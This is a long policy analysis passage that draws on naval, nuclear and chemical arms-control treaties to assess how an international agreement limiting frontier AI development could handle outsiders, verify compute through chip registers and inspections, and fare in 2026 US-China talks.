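The 1930 treaty had done more good in its early years. In Hall's account, it stopped Britain and the United States from starting an expensive cruiser race, and their fleets stayed roughly level until a new outside threat appeared in 1933–34. O'Brien (2017), in *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936*, also calls the naval treaties useful but limited. An AI agreement could likewise stop a race between American companies at first, even if it could not survive a strong Chinese challenge.

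Controls on suppliers did little to restrain Japan. Under the 1922 treaty, members could not build a warship for an outsider if it was larger than the treaty allowed for their own navies, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. The 1936 treaty also banned giving or selling warships to foreign navies. These rules could restrain a country that bought its warships abroad, but Japan had its own shipyards.

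### When a treaty has only two members

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had no clause about outsiders. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. China, which had not signed the treaty, kept building such missiles. In 2017 Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

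In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to accept the INF Treaty's missile ban, without success. The treaty let either member leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States withdrew under this provision on August 2, 2019.

In its formal notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty, the United States cited Russia's violation as the legal reason. American officials had publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and the NATO allies endorsed the accusation in December 2018. Russia said that the missile's range was just under the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold, and that American launchers in Romania broke the treaty. The United States could not accuse China of a violation because China had never joined.

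China's absence better explains why Washington had so little interest in saving the treaty. In October 2018 President Trump complained that Russia and China were both building these missiles while the United States held back. The day after the treaty ended, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put new missiles in Asia. Without the Russian violation, the United States would have lacked its strongest argument for leaving and much of its allies' support, but it would still have faced a growing number of Chinese missiles that it could not match on land.

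An escalator clause might have let the United States match China in Asia while keeping the ban in Europe. But these missiles are carried on trucks and can be flown between continents, which is one reason the original negotiators wanted a worldwide ban. A limit on AI would be even harder to relax in only one region, since a company can use the same model everywhere.

### A treaty that waits for the outsiders

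The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, tried to avoid leaving rivals outside by requiring 44 named countries to ratify it before it takes effect. These are the countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. India had opposed the treaty and objected to being on the list, because the requirement put pressure on it to give up a right it wanted to keep.

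Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 listed states, so any one of them can block it and use another's delay to excuse its own. The United States, China, Israel, Iran and Egypt have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify.

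Nuclear testing became rare even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect. In the quarter-century after 1998, only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. The other nuclear powers had stopped voluntarily, partly because they already had data from earlier tests and could simulate explosions on computers. The treaty's supporters built most of its monitoring network anyway, and its sensors detected all six North Korean tests. But members can't demand an inspection at a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

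### A trade ban that grew stricter

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, from any countries, and took effect in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons outright. It also limits trade with non-members, and the limits depend on how useful a chemical is for weapons:

| Chemicals | Example | Trade with a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no other use | Banned since 1997 |
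| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas that factories use to make plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave countries time to join before their companies lost trade. This worked on the United States, where chemical manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. As with the ozone treaty's trade ban, the countries threatening to restrict trade already included many important markets.

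The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, so the limits on trade with non-members have not persuaded every country to join. Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It gave up the weapons it declared, but later used chemical weapons again.

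These failures did not make other members rearm. A modern army has better weapons than poison gas, and a country that suffers a chemical attack can respond without using chemicals. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Under the naval treaties, by contrast, one suspected Japanese battleship was enough to make the United States want larger ones.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

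Negotiators could adapt five kinds of clause from these treaties, but companies could adopt only some of them without governments.

| Clause | A possible AI version | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation threshold | The rules start once five named developers accept them | Companies or states |
| Escalator | If an outsider exceeds the limit, signatories may raise it by a set amount | Companies or states |
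| Supplier controls | No advanced chips for developers that refuse safety tests | States |
| Inducements | Members receive safety tools, chips or help against attacks | Companies for tools, states for the rest |
| Withdrawal right | A member may leave after six months and loses the benefits of joining | Companies or states |

Requiring a minimum set of members to accept before the rules take effect helps a company that fears being the only one to slow down. If the five strongest American developers all had to accept, none would have to slow down before the others. But each would have a veto, so the list of required members should include only those whose absence would make the agreement pointless. Putting Moonshot or China on it would repeat the mistake of the test ban. Beijing could block the agreement by doing nothing, and an American company could praise the rules without having to follow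 them while it waited. It would be better to start the testing and security rules at once among a few members, and leave a long slowdown for a later stage that required China to join.

An escalator clause suits a speed limit, because signatories will probably abandon the limit anyway if an outsider gets far ahead. OpenAI adopted a one-company version in April 2025, when it said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A joint version could be stricter. If signatories agreed not to exceed a score of 100 on a common test and an outsider's model scored 110, the naval clause would let each member go as high as it thought necessary. A tighter clause would raise everyone's limit only to 110, and only after an independent tester had confirmed the outsider's score.

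The outsider would then control how fast the limit rose, but only after it had caught up, which took at least 16 months in the earlier illustration.

Proof would be easier to get than in 1938 if the outsider published its weights, since a tester could examine the model within days. A model that a Chinese company used only internally would be as hard to judge as the *Yamato* was. Signatories could treat a refusal to answer questions as evidence, as Hull did. This would give the outsider a reason to disclose, but it would also give a signatory tired of the limit an easy excuse to abandon it. The agreement should therefore specify what counts as evidence and who decides.

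Supplier controls need governments, because only governments can license exports and prosecute smugglers. American companies that jointly refused to deal with a competitor could face an antitrust suit for a group boycott. A developer can offer safety tools or shared warnings to anyone who joins, but it can't promise a foreign country chips or military protection.

Companies can write a notice period for leaving into a contract, although a court would enforce it only if the agreement itself was legal. North Korea's case suggests adding a penalty for leaving. Under American law, most nuclear cooperation agreements must let the United States demand its equipment and material back if the buyer tests a bomb or abandons inspections. A cloud company could similarly cut off a departing developer's access to rented chips, but nobody could take back the methods the developer had learned or the weights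 it had trained.

### Companies and governments as members

Basel rules bind private banks, while most arms treaties bind governments that own the weapons. Japan's navy declared that some of its cruisers met the 10,000-ton limit when they reportedly exceeded it by about 3,000 tons, according to Hall. No higher authority could order Japan to remove the excess. A regulator could give such an order to Anthropic or Google if Congress granted it the power. An AI agreement among democracies could in this respect be much easier to enforce on its members than an arms treaty.

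The same difference makes an arms treaty that covers only what the government owns a poor model for a deal with China. Moonshot and Alibaba are companies, so Beijing would have to control them the way a bank supervisor controls banks. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent among the five treaties because much of its daily burden falls on industry. Its members must make the banned activities crimes under their own laws, and private chemical plants must report what they produce and can be visited by international inspectors.

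Warships were also easier to limit than AI models. Hall notes that there were few naval powers and that ships were easy to measure, slow to build and hard to hide. There are few frontier developers too, but a company can improve a model after training it or copy it to another data centre within hours.

The naval limits also changed what governments built. After the 1922 treaty restricted battleships, designers produced heavy cruisers as close as possible to the 10,000-ton limit. Kaplan fears a similar shift in AI research if companies accept a cap on pretraining. The long break in building battleships weakened British shipyards and left one company with a near-monopoly on naval guns and armour. During a long pause in AI, companies could likewise lose engineers and suppliers they would need later, which gives them another reason to resist a pause.

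The comparison with banking is weaker when governments want the most capable models for themselves. A regulator can order a company to withhold a model from the public, but it may have little power over the same model in a military network. If the agreement exempted military use, each government would set its own limits, as Japan did after leaving the naval treaties in 1936.

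## Could limits on AI be inspected as nuclear material is?

Inspectors could check part of a limit on AI today. They could count chips and visit large data centres, much as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods and visit reactors. But they can't yet confirm what a cluster of chips is computing if its owner sets out to deceive them. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, whereas physicists know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb. Any threshold negotiators chose would also go out of date, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. Inspectors also need a country's permission to enter, which countries outside the agreement could refuse.

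### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's nuclear checks, called "safeguards", are meant to detect in time whether a country is diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty starts by declaring the type, amount and location of all its nuclear material. It also gives the agency the design of each plant, so inspectors know where material could enter or leave.

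The basic check is to compare each operator's ledger of nuclear material with what inspectors find. Inspectors count fuel assemblies, rods and containers of powder and take their own measurements, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. They can't watch every container in person, so they leave seals and cameras behind. If a seal is broken, they know to measure that container again, though the break doesn't prove theft. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

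The agency decides how thoroughly to inspect using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country could make one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*. A skilled designer could make a bomb with less, so these are planning figures and not safe limits, but they let inspectors calculate their chance of catching a country that cheats.

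Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A country that wants 8 kg has to empty four cans. If inspectors open 44 cans at random, the chance that they miss all four empty ones is

(56 × 55 × 54 × 53) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 0.09

so they have a 91% chance of finding at least one. The country could instead take 80 grams from every can, and for that reason inspectors also weigh some cans very precisely.

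The agency also sets deadlines for noticing a loss, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into parts for a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these deadlines determine how often inspectors visit. A document from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lists them: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year for material such as low-enriched uranium that needs much more processing. The IAEA (2025) cited the one-month goal that July when it told Iran that a check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

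### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Accounting can show that a declaration is correct without showing that it is complete. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s, and inspectors regularly found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they had no right to enter.

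The discovery changed the system, and Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat safeguards before 1991 as a separate stage in its history. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model "Additional Protocol", which countries can accept on top of their existing agreements. Those that do must report related activities, such as mining uranium and making centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take surface samples, which can reveal tiny traces of past nuclear work.

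Even with wider access, inspectors may not get a prompt answer. The IAEA eventually concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of an organised nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but it still could not say whether the material from them remained outside safeguards. An AI inspectorate would also have to check the sites a country declares and search for the ones it doesn't.

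### How chips differ from plutonium

Compute shares some of the properties that make it possible to inspect plutonium. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls it detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need big buildings and a lot of power, governments can deny a buyer advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations that chips perform. Because so few companies make the best chips, a register could track them from the time they leave the factory.

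An inspector learns much less from finding AI chips than from finding separated plutonium. Plutonium in that form has few peaceful uses, while the same chips can be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring data centres, identifies this range of uses as a particular difficulty for AI.

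Unlike plutonium, an AI model can also be duplicated by copying its weights, and the owner's records would show no loss. Inspectors therefore couldn't account for finished models as they do for fuel rods, and would need to catch a forbidden model before or during its training. Finally, the amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has changed little since 1945, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

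### Which checks work today?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of check that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table combines the paper's assessment with Ansari's readiness ratings and the findings on hidden data centres in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

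| Method | What it could show | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Not yet, but it needs no new science |
| Site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Yes, if the host country cooperates |
| Power measurement | Roughly how much computing a site does | Yes, as a coarse check |
| Checks on the computing itself | Whether chips did only the declared work | Only with an honest operator |
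| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nearly |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | How much a chip has computed, with a way to stop it | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | False declarations and hidden sites | Yes, with unknown reliability |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Undeclared data centres | Yes for most large sites, much less for small ones |

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each sale and move until the chip was scrapped. New chips would be fairly easy to include. For existing ones, Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's data, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips and link 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder but that about a million chips would stay unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each.

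Inspectors can then visit the registered sites and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest matching the chips' identifiers to the register and comparing the site's power use with what the declared chips should draw. If a data centre declared 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts, but drew 13, inspectors would have good reason to search for undeclared chips.

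The number of sites to visit looks manageable, at least for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That is probably an undercount, but it is close to the number of places where the IAEA already works. If inspectors had to cover every data centre above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s, they would have 10,000 to 30,000 sites to visit.

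#### Checking what the chips compute

A count doesn't show whether a company is training a forbidden model or serving customers with an old one. Software can help, because training and other work leave different patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators in that test weren't trying to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who were.

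An inspector can also check a training run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data it used next. The inspector picks two consecutive snapshots, starts from the earlier one, and runs the recorded data through it on a computer that both sides trust. If the result matches the later snapshot, that part of the record is probably accurate. Ansari still classes this method as research, partly because nobody has a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

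Researchers are now testing pieces of such a system. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. The fingerprinting proposal would monitor the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, giving inspectors raw evidence to compare with the operator's account. It would not detect an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical checks until research and equipment improve substantially.

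#### Putting the inspector inside the chip

Chips could also send evidence of their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. That is little compared with the value of the smuggling it might expose, but the timing doesn't show what the chip is doing.

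A tamper-resistant meter would be more useful for a limit on training. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to withstand tampering by a dishonest owner. Ansari quotes an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough chips. If chipmakers started at the beginning of 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement that begins sooner would have to rely mostly on people and on equipment outside the chips.

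#### Finding what nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden data centres will fail first as violations require less compute. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment. One satellite-image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

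These results assume that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Their estimate rests on one open study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A large secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal a site that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A promise of asylum would help an engineer who could reach a foreign embassy, but it would help less if the engineer's family remained under the control of the cheating government.

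### A draft treaty with numbers in it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these checks in a full treaty text. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their treaty is far stricter than anything the AI companies have proposed. The United States and China would lead it, and its halt on work toward superintelligence could last for decades.

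| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed only after inspectors approve it |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without a report |
| A cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

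The main limit is below the computation leading developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 that year, so the cluster rule would affect very few private individuals. Running efficiently, those 16 chips would perform 10²² operations in a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴.

In a big data centre, however, 10,000 H100s running at the same efficiency would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, so monthly inspections like those for nuclear material would come far too late. The treaty therefore calls for continuous monitoring with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and, at first, resident inspectors. The IAEA offers some precedent, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in place.

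Where inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The treaty could therefore start before the technical checks are ready, because confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming what it computes. But the rule could leave data centres worth billions of dollars idle, so better checks would make the treaty much cheaper to join.

Each country would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and report planned transfers 14 days ahead. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval before any training run in the middle band. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list.

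If someone suspected a secret site, the treaty's executive council could order a "challenge inspection", and the country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. A country could face up to 20 a year. But the council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and would need both to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having the two powers run their own intelligence efforts, but satellite images are a poor substitute for on-site inspection.

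#### What would happen to countries that stayed out

Countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to get AI chips, because members would normally refuse to sell them the chips or the machines that make them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests banning imports of AI services from outsiders and letting countries that join use the members' supervised computing clusters. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military action against its data centres.

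The plan would make China, today's most important outsider, a founder. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China halted too, they think the next country would probably need a couple of years. The treaty's chip controls would lengthen that period, but they would do much less if China stayed out. The MIRI team concedes that outsiders could keep improving their methods and gradually need fewer chips.

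### How a country would leave

If outsiders might overtake its members, an agreement also needs terms for leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a compute limit that the NATO countries and China have signed but some less capable countries have not. The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out what evidence of safety should allow members to relax the limit. If the members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

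A member could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind an outsider that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond at about the time the outsider finished. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

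MIRI's treaty makes leaving much less attractive. A departing country would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and members could still act against it afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence. These terms would deter a country from joining, building up its chips and then leaving, but they would also make governments more reluctant to sign, because a member that left when an outsider was catching up would have to give up the chips it needed to compete. Finke's terms would suit a first agreement between rivals better, but how long that agreement lasted would depend heavily on an outsider's progress.

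Finke's fixed term has a drawback too. If developers expected the limit to expire, they could spend its last months preparing a much larger training run. Inspectors would then have to watch for stockpiled chips and half-finished data centres, even if every training run stayed within the limit.

### A limit that has to keep falling

Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, as developers improve their methods. After two years, a developer would need only a ninth as much:

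10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 3) = 1.1 × 10²³ operations

A limit that stayed at 10²⁴ would by then allow much more capable models than intended. Members would have to cut it to a ninth of that level to hold capability constant.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. The table applies this range to the treaty's main limit.

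| Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent limit after two years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | 226 days |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ operations | 81 days |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²² operations | 26 days |

At the start, 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to train a model at the limit. Two years later, at the central rate, they could train an equally capable one in less than three months. To keep the two-year margin, the treaty would have to lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to two. Hidden sites would also become harder to find. A violation that required a data centre of 10,000 chips at the start would require about 1,100 after two years and 100 after a little more than four. Satellites have a good chance of finding a data centre with 10,000 chips, but almost no chance of finding one with 100.

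The true rate may now be higher. Ho's data end in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on AI to help with research. METR has estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, though some of that change may come from extra compute rather than better methods. If methods alone improved twice as fast, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the limit would have to drop 81-fold in two years. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

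Some proposals therefore include regular revisions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Under one plan, members would meet at least once a year to reconsider the figure, and another pair of researchers thought regulators might need to do so every couple of months. The Basel Committee would struggle to keep up. Basel II took about six years, and a threefold yearly fall compounds to a 729-fold fall over that time.

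MIRI's treaty lets its technical chief change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The treaty is also meant to slow the erosion of its thresholds by restricting research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, so interviews and employment records might reveal a large secret project, but they would be much less likely to reveal a few people with a good idea and ordinary computers. Banning such research would also stop work with many harmless uses, and few governments would accept that for the sake of a milder agreement on pacing.

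A pacing agreement could instead use compute to determine which models to test. A developer that used more than a certain amount would have to submit the finished model to capability tests, and what happened next would depend on the results. The threshold would still need revising, but setting it wrongly would mean testing too few or too many models, rather than automatically allowing a dangerous one.

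### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

Those tests require the kind of access that Amodei wants for embedded evaluators. A treaty inspector who counts chips learns how much computing a company could do, but an embedded evaluator can learn what the company is building and can notice that a model has become much better at hacking, even if its training used very little compute.

But embedded evaluators can work only inside companies that admit them, and even those companies could keep them away from a second cluster, leaving them in the same position as the inspectors who visited Tuwaitha before 1991. A chip register and independent power records could expose the hidden cluster. Members of a Basel-style agreement could use both methods on companies in their own territory without waiting for a global treaty, if national law gave their regulators a right of entry.

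None of those regulators could enter a data centre in China without Beijing's consent. They could use satellites, trade records and intelligence to estimate how many chips a developer such as Alibaba had, but they usually could not tell whether those chips were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

Nuclear inspectors sometimes work in places outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to it, but Scher and colleagues note that it admits the IAEA under an arrangement with the United States. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspections of particular facilities, often because a foreign supplier made that a condition of sale. Inspectors could likewise visit a European cluster that Moonshot rented on condition of safety tests, but they would learn nothing about what the company did with its chips in China.

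## Would the United States and China accept binding limits?

Neither government would accept binding limits on AI development today. Both say that humans must stay in control of AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking. But President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media treat Amodei's proposal for one as a plan to hold China back. An agreement about accidents is more likely, because either country's mistakes could harm the other.

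### What Beijing objects to

China's Foreign Ministry responded two days after Amodei published his first essay. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest. Guo called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" but did not say whether China would ever slow down.

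The state tabloid Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, was more specific and called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial objected above all to the order of Amodei's steps. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) summarizes the editorial as saying that he wants to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. The editorial said he would do this through bans on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China, action against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights. It also warned that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

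China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The same article also said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. Editorials are not negotiating positions, and these were written partly for foreign readers, but both papers attacked the terms of Amodei's offer more than the idea that advanced AI is dangerous.

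Xi Jinping's principle is that AI must always remain under human control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs pairs this principle with a plan for a "smart economy and smart society" by 2035, and a text published by Fudan University compares development and security to the two wings of a bird. A government could cite the principle of human control to support either a pause or racing ahead with better safeguards, and so far Xi has not used it to support a pause.

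China is also building its own organisation. Fortune (2026) reported that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China in July 2026 to create the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, sees it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, the new body focuses on open-source models and the Global South. Beijing could one day adopt safety rules through it without appearing to follow Washington. It could also give outsiders a second set of rules to choose from, a problem the Basel Committee never faced.

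### Washington's several positions

Trump dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The same weekend, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

By November Trump sounded more flexible, though not consistently. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but that he would refuse any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). On the same trip he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super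 intelligence", the administration's name for all AI.) His opposition to globalist regulation seems hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres.

Trump's cabinet disagrees about China too. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as willing to sell American chips to China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as more hawkish. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, shares Lutnick's view. Trump said he wanted to sell only older chips and could accept selling none, and added that China would make its own. Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the AI talks, says the United States "must stay ahead". He thinks strong American models are also the best defence against attacks that use Chinese ones.

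The companies are just as divided. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, while Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg resisted it, according to The Brussels Times. Nvidia has a clear reason to resist, because a slowdown would reduce its chip sales and it has already lost customers in China to export controls. In Congress, a few Democrats want more than any company has proposed. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

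This makes bargaining difficult for Beijing. If it made concessions in exchange for access to chips, it would be relying on Lutnick's side to win the argument and to keep winning it after the next election.

### What the September summit produced

Trump and Xi agreed in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Foreign Ministry's announcement. Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own list of results.

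The Chinese and American lists contain the same two items on AI. Item seven of the eight in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), differs mainly in using "Super Intelligence" for AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

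Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or limits what a developer may train or release. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could send a warning through the channel, but the published wording would not require it to.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

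The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Since then American officials have announced more than either government has written down:

| When (2026) | What they agreed | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To hold official talks on AI | China's Foreign Ministry |
| September, Washington | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments, in writing |
| November, Shenzhen | Humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI | Bessent, in a television interview |
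| November, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, at a press conference |

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. It reports that Xi called for more "communication and coordination" on AI's security risks. KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply to the two countries or when negotiators would work on them.

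The military understanding is clearer, and it extends Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments haven't decided which operations count as major or how much a human has to do, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also wouldn't slow the training of AI models, and Bessent himself called the AI race and the military understanding "two very different" matters. The leaders have another chance to agree to more in December, when Trump hosts the G20 summit in Miami.

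### Who should be in the room first?

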